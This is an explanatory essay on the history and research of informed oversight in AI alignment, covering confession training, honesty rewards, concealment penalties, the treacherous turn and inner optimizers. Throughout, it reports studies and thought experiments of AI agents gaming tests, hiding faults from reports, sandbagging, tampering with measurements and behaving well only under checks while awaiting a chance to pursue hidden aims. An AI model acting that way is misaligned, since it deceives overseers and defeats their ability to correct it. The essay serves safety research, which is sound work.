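*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a design that gives the explainer access to more information. The explainer is an "honest persona" made from a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training the persona to be honest can't change the answers. Once the adapter is on, the persona can draw on whatever the underlying model has learned. However, any further training of the underlying model would also change the persona.

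Christiano's remaining idea was to keep a single agent but train its outputs and its reports separately. Normally, training uses one reward to adjust everything the agent did in an attempt. With separate gradients (a gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the agent's settings), training would use the score to adjust only how the agent produces outputs, and informativeness to adjust only how it produces reports. Training would then no longer discourage reports that lower the score.

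Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, provide some evidence about what happens without this separation. They trained small language models on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. Most of the models had first learned to admit when an answer was wrong, but the reward then depended only on solving the puzzle. The training method compares several attempts at a puzzle and makes everything in the worse attempts less likely. Admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts, so training discourages them along with the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 relevant groups of attempts.

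In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, the share of failures that the model admitted was 19 percentage points higher on average when the admission was shielded from the answer's reward. Three pairs are too few to establish the size of the effect. The larger experiments also suggest that pressure from the answer's reward isn't the main influence on whether a model admits failure. When the reward doesn't depend on the model's reports, their honesty seems to depend largely on chance. In 20 runs of the same unshielded procedure, the share of failures admitted ended between 26% and 90%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. The average rate of admission fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and it rose in half the runs.

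### Penalties for what the report leaves out

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight* proposes penalizing concealment rather than rewarding disclosure. Suppose a hidden copy gets a reward of 0.9 if undetected, original work gets 0.6, and the overseer detects one hidden copy in 1,000. The penalty then has to exceed about 299 for copying to have a lower expected reward than original work (0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × penalty < 0.6).

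The scheme can also include a report from the agent, which the overseer uses to score the output. The overseer then draws a hint at random and applies the penalty if the hint makes the output look worse than the report did. A disclosed copy earns its proper score of 0, a hidden copy has an expected reward below 0.6, and original work earns 0.6. In theory, original work therefore has the highest expected reward, which no value of λ could achieve.

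Saunders suggests two sources of hints for offences in general. One is a random selection of locations in a record of the agent's memory, assuming that a forbidden output leaves a recognisable trace somewhere. The overseer would then only need to see a revealing location occasionally, and wouldn't have to understand the whole computation. The other is the set of all texts up to some maximum length. This set includes a description of any offence that words can describe, even one that nobody has listed, but nearly all the texts are gibberish, so the chance of detection would be minute. Saunders also warns that the set contains strange texts, such as ones that would convince the overseer that every safe action is forbidden.

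In the discussion of his proposal, Saunders argued that the agent would never need to experience the penalty, because it could work out the expected reward itself. A commenter objected that a reinforcement learner acquires its preferences only through training, so penalties can influence it only if they occur during training. With one detection in 1,000 copies, they would rarely occur.

Saunders suggested showing the agent ready-made examples of plagiarism, each with its penalty. The commenter replied that the agent couldn't tell from these examples whether the penalty was for plagiarism or only for the methods shown, so it could still expect to get away with a method nobody had thought to include. Saunders then proposed an agent that could ask what penalty a given action would carry and use the answers in its calculations, but he acknowledged that he didn't yet have an exact design.

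### Flaws that a model can recognise but not explain

All these incentives assume that the agent could write an informative report if it had a reason to. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related ability in language models. They trained models to summarise what a text says about a given topic, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques pointing them out. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

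The researchers also compared how well the models could recognise a flaw with how well they could point it out. They chose between two answers from the same model in two ways. In one, they picked the answer that the model itself judged less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers picked the answer with the less serious flaw. If the model's own judgement picks better answers than its critiques do, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

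On the summaries, the model's judgement picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin for large and small models. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the task and that it isn't clear whether anyone can close it in general.

Part of the gap may come from indirect cues rather than hidden knowledge of particular flaws. For example, a model might recognise the style of a person who often writes poor summaries and mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it. The comparison also slightly favours the critiques because a person checks them, so the model can succeed with a criticism that was little more than a guess.

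These models learned to write critiques by imitating human ones. They were not rewarded for getting bad answers past a judge, so their training gave them no reason to hide flaws. The gap on the summaries therefore suggests that removing the motive to conceal wouldn't be enough to make an agent's reports complete. Saunders and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't deal with problems a model can't put into words.

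More recent agents can often describe what they did wrong and still don't tell the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which agents built on five models cheated on programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. The agent recognised the conflict in its written reasoning in 97% of the episodes, but disclosed it even partly in its report to the user in only 55%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 88% and 61%.

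Even the 55% is an overestimate, because it includes reports that mentioned the special behaviour without saying it broke the specification. Some agents called the behaviour a "calibration expectation" or a "compatibility value". A user who read either phrase would probably not realise that the program was written to pass a particular test.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report more honestly on their own answers. After the model answers a user, another message asks it for a "confession", which lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, and nothing in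 the confession can lower that reward.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tried it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it broke them 40% of the time, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

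OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. By Christiano's standard, such cases aren't failures of informed oversight, since the agent had no knowledge to share. But OpenAI could count a confession as missed only if it knew from another source that the model had misbehaved. The 4.4% therefore can't include misbehaviour that the model didn't confess and the evaluators didn't detect, which is when an overseer most needs a confession.

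The reward model that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so the agent might learn to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, answer that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more on the task. Suppose also that falsely denying the cheating would deceive the reward model half the time. If the agent instead admits to cheating and shows how it did so, the reward model can easily confirm it. Admitting earns more than denying as long as the reward model accepts a true admission more than half the time.

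In the plagiarism example, the source text is a short proof that a novel is a copy. Under ordinary scoring, the agent lowers its score by supplying that proof, but a reward for honest confession gives it a reason to do so. The overseer also doesn't need to be nearly as good at catching copies. Suppose she detects 10% of them, and accepts a true admission 99% of the time because she can compare the novel with the book the agent names. At that detection rate, copying still earns a higher score than original work. But an agent that copies does better to confess, because a false denial succeeds only 90% of the time.

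The margin disappears if the fault is hard enough to detect. In an online discussion of the method, a commenter imagined an agent that has subtly tampered with the measurements used to judge it. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as wrong. The agent therefore succeeds 99.9% of the time if it hides the tampering but 95% of the time if it reveals it, so it does best by confessing to a few small faults and leaving out the tampering. The commenter suggested a large bonus for the most serious fault that the agent accurately confesses. One of the OpenAI researchers replied that they were heavily penalising agents for leaving out any tampering and were looking at ways to give the judge more computing time than the agent.

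If the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, a bonus of this kind wouldn't give the agent a reason to commit serious faults, because it would train only the confession. If the bonus also trained the answer, it would act like a λ above 0.9, and the agent would gain by doing something bad and then confessing it.

The same commenter described a worse possibility, in which the agent has learned to say what a person would say after looking at the visible evidence. If that evidence looks fine, the agent's confession is "this is fine", and checking that statement is as hard as checking the original answer. This is an example of the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

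One possible response is to train the agent on faults that the trainers created themselves, so that they know what an honest report would contain, and hope that the honesty carries over to faults they don't know about. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports promising results from training models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The researchers then told the models to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's task without being caught. Questioning the trained models detected the hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that every hidden objective is found with no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. However, the researchers supplied the hidden objectives themselves, and models might find it harder to report objectives they acquired in some other way.

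Models can also make false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to traits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting itself. For four of these traits, it made false admissions on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If the overseer acted on a false admission of copying without checking the supposed source, an honest author would lose her credit.

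Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to admit it and to state that it had therefore broken an instruction. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model has a reason to do badly on that test because it reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

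The confession's format partly addresses MIRI's question about offences that nobody has listed, because the model writes the list of instructions itself. But Barak and colleagues expect that a model might answer honestly about what its trainers ask and still leave out problems they didn't know to ask about. They think the model's written reasoning may reveal those problems better than confessions do, and they recommend using both.

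### What happens to the copying?

Separate rewards remove the agent's motive to hide a copy but not its motive to make one. In the earlier example, a copy still scores 0.9 and original work 0.6, and the agent receives a separate reward for its report either way, so it earns the most by copying and then admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare their method to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and collect a reward while keeping what it gained by misbehaving.

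OpenAI observed this combination in an experiment with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge rated the answers more highly even as their true accuracy fell. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

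The overseer could then use the confession to correct the answer's score. If it gives 0 to every copy the agent admits to, original work scores highest, at 0.6, as long as the agent keeps admitting to copies. But the answer now scores higher when the confession that follows is less damaging, so the agent again has a motive to hide copying. This is true even if training never lowers the reward for the confession itself, because the confession depends on the answer. Training would favour answers that lead to incomplete confessions, such as copies from sources the agent can't name afterwards.

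An answer could also contain material that misleads the agent when it writes the confession. The OpenAI researcher who replied to the commenter called this a model trying to "jailbreak itself", and said they didn't yet know how to prevent it. He was discussing models with long-term goals of their own, but training that lowers an answer's score because of what the confession reveals could produce the same behaviour in a model without such goals.

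Saunders's 2017 post proposes a way for the overseer to use the agent's disclosures without penalising the outputs they describe. She scores each output before reading its explanation, using what she has learned from earlier explanations, and rewards an explanation only if she learns something new from it. The first time the agent presents a copy and explains how it deceived her, it earns 0.9 for the copy and a further reward for the explanation. If it tries the same trick again, she recognises it, and neither the copy nor the explanation earns anything. Original work, which earns 0.6, is then the better choice. The agent has no reason to withhold the first explanation, because training treats each attempt separately, so the later loss doesn't count against the earlier attempt.

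A developer could use confessions this way by treating them as bug reports on its training tasks. When the model confesses that it added false word counts, the developer can replace the weak judge with a program that counts the words, and the trick stops working in every later letter. Saunders recognised that the method depends on explanations that apply beyond a single case. He also expected a period in which the agent could carry out a deception but couldn't yet explain it well enough for the overseer to detect it. A confession that names the book behind a copied novel is less useful than one about false word counts, because it protects the overseer only against further copies of that book. If the library holds 10,000 novels, the agent could still collect the full reward for copying each of the other 9,999.

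## Why was the problem framed around hidden features of outputs and not hidden aims?

Confessions and the faults discussed in the 2016 texts, such as a copied novel or a message hidden in a picture, concern things the agent has already done. An agent might also have a hidden aim, which is a goal it pursues but doesn't show and that its trainers didn't intend. It could write honest, original essays for years because good essays keep it in use, and every essay would deserve its score.

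Researchers knew about this danger before 2016. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it the "treacherous turn". A system whose aims its makers would reject behaves well while it is weak or watched, because otherwise they would change it or switch it off. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues those aims openly. Bostrom warned against confining a system, watching it, and releasing it if it behaves well for long enough. Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that the system is only waiting for its release. A waiting system and a well-meaning one would both pass this test, so after a thousand days of good behaviour the chance is still 10%.

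No known text from 2016 explains why informed oversight leaves out hidden aims, so any explanation has to be inferred from what the researchers wrote at the time. The two best-supported explanations are that Christiano had left the problem of hidden aims to whoever designs the learning algorithm, and that MIRI's agenda covered incentives to deceive under a separate heading.

### Christiano's assumption that training works

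Christiano's "The informed oversight problem" assumes that training works, so the agent has no aim that competes with its score. The agent will copy a novel if copies score well, but it won't write a worse novel for some purpose of its own or wait for a chance to escape. Under this assumption, the only remaining problem is getting the score right.

MIRI's terminology is consistent with this framing. Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome. For an agent trained on scores, the obvious objective is the score, but the definition also allows for a trained system that optimizes something else. Elsewhere in the agenda, they find it hard to see, even in principle, how anyone could be confident that a system is learning people's true goals and not superficially similar ones. The terminology alone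 is therefore weak evidence that they had ruled out a separate aim.

Better evidence comes from Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), which he last edited on 11 February, before he published "The informed oversight problem". *Handling adversarial errors* concerns the mistakes that a system keeps making after its initial training. For some learning methods, researchers can prove that the total number of mistakes will stay below a limit, but they can't say when the mistakes will happen. Christiano wanted systems that would survive a few mistakes even at the worst possible moments, and he called mistakes with this timing adversarial errors.

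He used a scheme he had recently proposed to show how much damage one mistake can do. A learner says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the trainer asks the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the first answer if all three are consistent. The trainer then chooses one of the halves and splits it again. After about 13 splits, only one number is left, and a person checks by hand whether it is prime.

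If the learner never makes a mistake, this procedure guarantees that every answer is right. But suppose the learner wrongly treats 1 as prime. Its answers are then wrong for the whole range and for every smaller range that includes 1, but all its answers are consistent with one another. If the trainer chooses the halves at random, the check exposes the mistake only when it ends at the number 1, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts. Until then, the learner receives full reward for a wrong answer. Christiano concluded that his proposal was completely unsatisfactory.

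He then considered whether a system might produce such errors on purpose. In his thought experiment, people live in a world full of challenges and have one child for each challenge they solve. Aliens built this world to breed good problem-solvers, whom they will use on similar challenges that matter outside it. The people may come to love solving challenges, but they will probably care about other things too. If they discover the arrangement, they might deliberately give a wrong answer, perhaps one that helps them escape.

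Training a model also involves trying many candidates and keeping those that perform well. Some do well because they have the properties the trainers wanted, while others have what Christiano calls a "survival instinct" and recognise that they must perform well to survive training. The two kinds can't be told apart until the pressure of training is removed, when the second kind may start working towards its own survival. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn in a trained model, and Christiano described it before he published his main post on informed oversight.

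His answer was to keep training the system while it is in use. Whenever a model with its own agenda misbehaves, it loses some reward, and training shifts towards a model that simply does the task. This limits how long the misbehaviour can continue, depending on how often the overseer reviews the system. If she reviews 1% of decisions, chosen at random, the system makes 99 unreviewed bad decisions on average before the first one that is penalised. A limit of ten penalised mistakes would therefore allow about 1,000 bad decisions.

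This works only if the surrounding system can survive those decisions and training can find an honest model. Christiano acknowledged that it could fail in many ways. He classed the extreme cases, such as a search that finds no reliable model, as failures of the learning algorithm. He wrote that designing good learning algorithms might be the hardest part of controlling AI, "but for now I'm happy to set it aside". He would be satisfied with reducing the rest of the problem to building learning systems with certain formal guarantees.

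That sentence is the closest thing to a stated reason. It separates building a learner that reliably pursues its reward from choosing that reward. Informed oversight is part of choosing the reward, while a survival instinct that training can't remove is a problem with building the learner. The post is about learning systems in general and never mentions informed oversight, so the connection is an inference. But it explains why a researcher who had just described a treacherous model then stated a problem in which no such model can occur.

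There is also a practical reason to work on the scores first, although Christiano doesn't give it in the post. Continued training weakens a treacherous model only if its score falls when it misbehaves, so the overseer has to recognise the bad output. If she gives a copied novel a score of 0.9, a model that copies novels for its own purposes keeps its reward, and training doesn't favour its rivals over it. Christiano's remedy for hidden aims therefore depends on a solution to informed oversight, at least for misbehaviour that the overseer can't easily see.

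### Where MIRI's agenda put deceptive aims

MIRI's agenda discusses deceptive aims at the beginning, where it explains why the research is needed. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that can represent what its programmers believe and want, and whose objective function contains an error. If the programmers discover the error, they will correct it, and the system will stop pursuing its current objective. Judged by that objective, the correction is a loss, so the system has an incentive to conceal the error.

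Suppose the system expects to achieve 100 units of its current objective if nobody notices the error and 20 if the programmers correct it. Reporting the error gives it 20. Hiding the error with an even chance of success gives it an expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. The system doesn't need to dislike people or value secrecy to choose to hide the error. Taylor and colleagues refer readers to Bostrom and to Yudkowsky for detailed discussions, and to Benson-Tilsen and Soares for a simple formal version.

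To address this danger, they wanted objectives that don't give a system an incentive to deceive its operators, rather than a better way for the programmers to judge outputs. They made this the last of their eight topics, "averting instrumental incentives". That topic starts from an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to resist changes to the goal, avoid destruction and acquire resources. Deceiving the operators can help it do all three.

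Such incentives are hard to remove. If a programmer rewards a system for shutting down when asked, and the reward is large enough, the system will have a reason to make people want to shut it down, for example by behaving alarmingly. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that had no incentive to cause or prevent a change in its objective, preserved its operators' ability to make later changes, and held reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism for making them. They knew of no design that met all these conditions.

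Researchers were already working on parts of this problem. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had studied corrigibility, or accepting correction from one's operators, and Orseau and Armstrong had studied systems that don't learn to avoid interruption. Taylor and colleagues thought these designs had major shortcomings. Others hoped that a system unsure of its goal would treat its operators carefully because they were its best source of information about that goal. But the system would be careful only while it remained unsure. If it became confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it might try to acquire enough resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

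The agenda therefore covered both dangers, and its conclusion treats them separately. Taylor and colleagues group informed oversight with two other topics that would help people oversee a system, and say that the eighth topic would help avert incentives to deceive people. Their discussion of informed oversight also cites Soares and colleagues' work on manipulation and deception, so they evidently saw a connection between the two dangers.

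This explanation has two limits. The agenda came out in July 2016, so it can't explain why Christiano and jessicat had framed the problem as they did in February and March. Also, in the agenda's opening example, the system with an incentive to conceal is one whose programmers specified its objective wrongly. They could in principle find the error by rereading what they wrote. A goal that the system acquired in training, and that nobody wrote down, would be harder to find. None of the eight topics is specifically about such goals, although the agenda's remark about learning superficially similar goals comes close.

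### Explanations that fit less well

Another possible reason is that approval-directed agents were supposed to have no long-range aims. Taylor and colleagues use these agents to introduce informed oversight, and report the hope that a system could optimize human approval without many harmful side effects. An agent that cares only about the rating of its next action has little reason to keep up a deception for years. If researchers took this for granted, inaccurate ratings would be the main remaining danger.

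This fits Christiano's hopes for the design and probably influenced his choice of problem. But it describes the agent designers want, and training may give them a different one. A system that seeks approval for its own sake can earn the same ratings as one that seeks it as a step towards something else. jessicat also presented informed oversight as an obstacle for other approaches based on reinforcement learning, including ones whose agents may plan far ahead. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the 2016 work.

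The agent's limited ability may also explain the framing. The agent in the 2016 texts is less capable than its overseer, and a treacherous turn requires some understanding of the overseer and how she would react to the truth. A simple text generator has no such understanding, so its designers had no reason to ask whether it had hidden aims.

However, an agent can be less capable than its overseer and still be very capable. Christiano intended to strengthen both together, so the later agents in his plan would be far more capable than a simple text generator. A less capable agent can also be treacherous, just as an employee can pretend to be loyal to a more intelligent manager who can't see what the employee wants. Taylor and colleagues rejected any method that would fail once a system thought of a particular strategy. By that standard, the weakness of early agents would have been a poor reason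 to ignore hidden aims.

MIRI may also have chosen topics that researchers could work on immediately. Taylor and colleagues say in their abstract that they want to highlight machine-learning topics that "appear tractable today". In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is short for the agenda's title), a researcher who had worked on it recalls thinking, around March 2016, that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. Researchers then could train a small system to write text or draw pictures and test whether a judge noticed copying or hidden messages, but obtaining a system with a hidden aim would have been much harder.

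But the agenda also included hard topics. Taylor and colleagues say they spend more time on entirely new research directions than on extending existing programmes. Tractability may have influenced how they illustrated informed oversight, but they still listed the removal of incentives to deceive as a topic, even though they had no satisfactory design for it. Tractability also can't explain Christiano's earlier posts, which he didn't write to meet MIRI's criteria.

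### The idea of an inner optimizer

In 2016, researchers had only begun to describe how a hidden aim could arise from training. The central idea is an inner optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants and produced people, who plan and pursue goals of their own. Many of those goals were once correlated with having descendants, but people now pursue them even while using contraception.

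*Mesa-Optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. The entry then lists an Arbital article, probably from 2016, and two posts Jessica Taylor wrote while at MIRI. Its primary reference is "Risks from Learned Optimization", which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019. The term "mesa-optimizer" has since largely replaced "inner optimizer" and the even earlier "daemon".

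Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes how a system may turn into an optimizer with its own goals, called a daemon, when a process puts heavy pressure on it to perform well. For example, an advanced AI might improve one of its internal components so intensively that the component starts trying to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The component could then take over the AI that created it.

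The article lists four conditions and says that at least one should hold wherever an AI system is under such pressure:

- The pressure is reliably too weak to create a daemon.
- The component is too simple to contain one, however strong the pressure.
- The AI understands the danger well enough to avoid creating one.
- Any new optimizer that the AI creates shares all of its goals and safety properties.

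These conditions concern the strength of the optimization, the kind of program it acts on, and what an advanced AI understands and builds. None of them involves an overseer who scores outputs. According to the article, the first condition seemed to hold for every system that existed at the time, although nobody could be sure. A researcher who accepted this would have seen inner optimizers as a problem for future designs, whereas plagiarism could already occur in a simple system.

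Christiano approached the same idea from another direction. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, he argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". The universal prior is an idealised prediction method that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it as a standard for perfect learning from data.

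Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument, using "Solomonoff prior" as another name for the universal prior. A short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws. The Game of Life, for instance, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, and it can produce very complicated patterns. Some of these universes may contain intelligent beings with preferences. If those beings worked out that somebody was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could arrange for their universe to contain data that matched that person's observations. After predicting correctly for a long time, they could give a false prediction when it served their interests.

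The argument is controversial, and the person who dates it to 2016 says it never made sense to them. But it has the same structure as the story of the survival instinct: in both, somebody chooses a model because it has performed well so far, but past performance doesn't show whether the model is simply accurate or has its own reasons for being accurate. The universal prior is also very different from a teacher marking essays, which may be why Christiano kept the two topics apart.

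The idea was still unfinished, which helps to explain why nobody built it into the problem statement. That can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano had already clearly described a model that behaves well in training in order to survive. But in 2016 he had little evidence that the danger was real. He warned readers that this part of his post was "very weird", and said he didn't know whether anything so outlandish could happen.

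### Signs that the authors had deception in mind

An example in Christiano's "Adequate oversight", from 21 February 2016, doesn't fit the later problem statement. In it, an agent hides an encrypted message in its output to get a reward from outside. The message is a hidden feature of the output, but the agent's reason for including it is unrelated to the overseer's score. In Taylor and colleagues' version, which uses pictures of cats, the system has no stated motive for sending the message.

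An outside reward can stop honest scoring from getting an agent's best effort. In the earlier example of the two essays, the agent expected a score of 0.72 for the bold essay and 0.6 for the cautious one, and a fully informed teacher could get its best effort by scoring honestly. Suppose a third party now offers the agent something it values as much as 0.2 of a mark for submitting the cautious essay. That essay is then worth 0.8 to the agent, so the agent submits it even though the bold essay is better and the teacher has judged both correctly.

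Training on the scores would gradually weaken this preference, because the agent loses 0.12 each time it acts on it, but would not weaken an aim that never lowers the score. Christiano's assumption that training works excludes both kinds of aim, which makes the mathematics of informed oversight much simpler. An accurate estimate of an output's value is then enough to get the agent's best effort, whereas the overseer would otherwise also have to know what else the agent wants.

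Taylor and colleagues also distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight by its focus on systems that are complex and "potentially deceptive". The phrase is ambiguous, because a rewritten copy of a novel deceives its readers even if the machine that produced it was only optimizing its score. They also warn that a highly capable system might manipulate its supervisors or get around their efforts. This warning is harder to read as a description of outputs alone, because it suggests a system that treats supervision as an obstacle.

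*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a later account of the agenda's problems from the Future of Life Institute, still focuses on what the agent does. It describes the purpose of informed oversight as discouraging "covert actions" so that operators can monitor their effects more easily. "Covert" implies concealment, but the problem is still to reveal particular actions.

The 2016 authors left hidden aims out of the problem statement but discussed them elsewhere, sometimes within weeks or a few pages, so they are very unlikely to have overlooked them. They still may not have excluded them deliberately, since researchers often choose a formal problem because it is easy to state and only later notice what it leaves out. Christiano's remark about setting learning algorithms aside suggests that his choice was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues made no comparable remark and may simply have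 adopted his framing along with his examples.

### What became of the problem and the agenda

Christiano later noted that by the end of 2016, informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. MIRI's agenda was then only about five months old, and it did not last long either.

The agenda assumed a scenario that one reply under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* described as relatively pessimistic. Researchers might have little time before AI systems matched human abilities in general, and those systems might use methods not much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

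MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reports that senior staff had reassessed their views since the previous August and now gave more weight to one part of this scenario, an early arrival of general AI. This change doesn't by itself explain why MIRI set the 2016 agenda aside. The agenda was designed for a future with little time, so the change might have been expected to strengthen the case for it.

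Work on the agenda continued for a while. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists three research workshops that year, which covered the agenda, MIRI's older programme of 2014 and Christiano's research. But *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* explains that its author had by then stopped working on the agenda's problems. It stresses that the statement is personal and doesn't speak for MIRI or anyone else involved.

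*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* describes plans to continue the older programme and explore new research directions. MIRI wanted to run more experiments and put some of its ideas into working software, so it was looking for exceptional software engineers, especially those with machine learning experience. These engineering-heavy projects became its main focus and remained so until 2020.

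The agenda covered informed oversight and incentives to deceive in one programme of eight topics, though they were separate problems. After MIRI set the programme aside, researchers mostly pursued them in different lines of work. Those working on debate, critiques and confessions studied how to judge an output, while those working on inner optimizers studied what a trained system is trying to achieve.

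## Would an overseer who saw every flaw in the outputs also find a hidden aim?

Suppose an overseer has completely solved informed oversight, so she knows everything the agent knows about how good each output is. She catches every copied novel and invented figure, and her scores equal the outputs' true value. She could still be training a system with a hidden aim, because an agent can have a bad reason for producing a good output.

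Hidden aims and flawed outputs can occur together or separately:

| | No hidden aim | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sound output | An agent writes an original essay because original essays score well | An agent writes an original essay because good work keeps it in use until it can pursue its own aim |
| Flawed output | An agent copies an essay because copies score well | An agent writes a program containing a fault that it intends to use later |

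Copying doesn't require a hidden aim. In the earlier example, it spread because copies scored 0.9 and original work scored 0.6. If the overseer recognises every copy and scores it 0, training eliminates copying.

She also catches the fault in the program, because the agent knows about it. She gives the program a low score, and training makes such programs less common. But she can't tell whether training has changed the aim behind the fault or only taught the agent not to act on it in programs like this one, because the agent's scores could be the same either way.

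If an agent that is waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden aim writes an original essay, the overseer will find nothing in the essay to catch. If it is as good as an honest agent's essay, both score 0.6, and training does not favor either agent.

A score of 0.6 is right for the waiting agent's essay if the true value, *U*, covers only the essay. If *U* covers everything the essay leads to, the score is too high. The essay earns the agent trust that it will later abuse, so it is worth less than an identical essay from an honest agent. The hidden aim is then a hidden feature of the output, and an overseer who knew everything relevant would mark the essay down. This wider definition makes hidden aims part of informed oversight, but it doesn't make them easier to find. The overseer would have to know the aim to give the right score, and she can't learn it from the essay.

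### What 10,000 sound outputs can show

Suppose the overseer checks 10,000 outputs from an honest system and 10,000 from a waiting one, and finds no flaws in either set. If a system produces flawed outputs at a rate *p*, and each check is independent, its chance of passing them all is

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

When *p* is 0.03%, the system has about a 5% chance of passing every check. A system with a higher rate would be even less likely to pass, so a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks.

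The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the ones she checked. Even for those inputs, it is useful but not very strict, because a system that produces a million outputs a day could still produce 300 flawed ones. To bring the limit down to one in a million, she would need to check about three million outputs without finding a flaw.

The waiting system's behaviour depends on whether it can get away with pursuing its aim. If it can tell the inputs in the check from those that give it a real opportunity, it may produce flawed outputs only on the latter. The overseer's limit of 0.03% would then be correct for inputs like those she checked, even if the rate on the others were 100%. If she checked another million inputs of the same kind, the limit would fall, but she would still learn nothing about the others.

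The waiting system may not be perfect at this. If it sometimes mistakes a check for a real opportunity, it will occasionally misbehave where the overseer can see it. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that a system has a hidden aim, and that an honest system always passes. Her suspicion after 10,000 clean checks depends on how often a waiting system would slip:

| Chance that a waiting system slips on one check | Chance that it passes all 10,000 | Overseer's suspicion afterwards |
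|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 10% |

The checks would almost certainly expose a system that slips once in a thousand times, but they provide little evidence about one that slips once in a hundred thousand. More capable systems will probably slip less often. If so, the same clean record is weaker evidence about a capable system than about a simple one. The overseer can't determine the slip rate from the record.

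The overseer could make her checks more like real use by reviewing decisions the system makes while it is working. In the plan Christiano described in early 2016, she reviews a random 1% of them. If nothing in an input indicates whether she will review the output, the system can't behave well only when she is looking. But her sample contains only situations that have already come up. If the system is waiting to act on a hidden aim until it controls something important, no sample of its work before then will include that situation.

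### Is it the same problem as inner optimizers?

Christiano's "Thoughts on reward engineering" appeared in 2019 in a series about his plan for strengthening the agent and the overseer together. Several readers asked in the comments how informed oversight related to hidden aims. He had recently restated the problem in a post called "Informed oversight", where he used the example of the agent that defends a computer network to argue that the overseer has to understand everything the agent understands. "We need to be able to detect any trouble that the agent deliberately causes", he wrote.

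One commenter was puzzled by the word "deliberately" and asked why the agent would be trying to cause trouble. Christiano answered with the example of the agent that disables the alarm. That agent causes harm on purpose, but only to get the reward it was trained on, so this example, like the copied essay, involves no hidden aim.

Another commenter then described an agent that does have a hidden aim. It searches for plans that serve a malicious purpose and chooses one that looks good to the overseer. The first commenter doubted that such an agent would survive training. A similar agent that gave slightly more weight to looking good and slightly less to the malicious purpose would score higher, so continued training should move towards it until the malicious purpose was gone.

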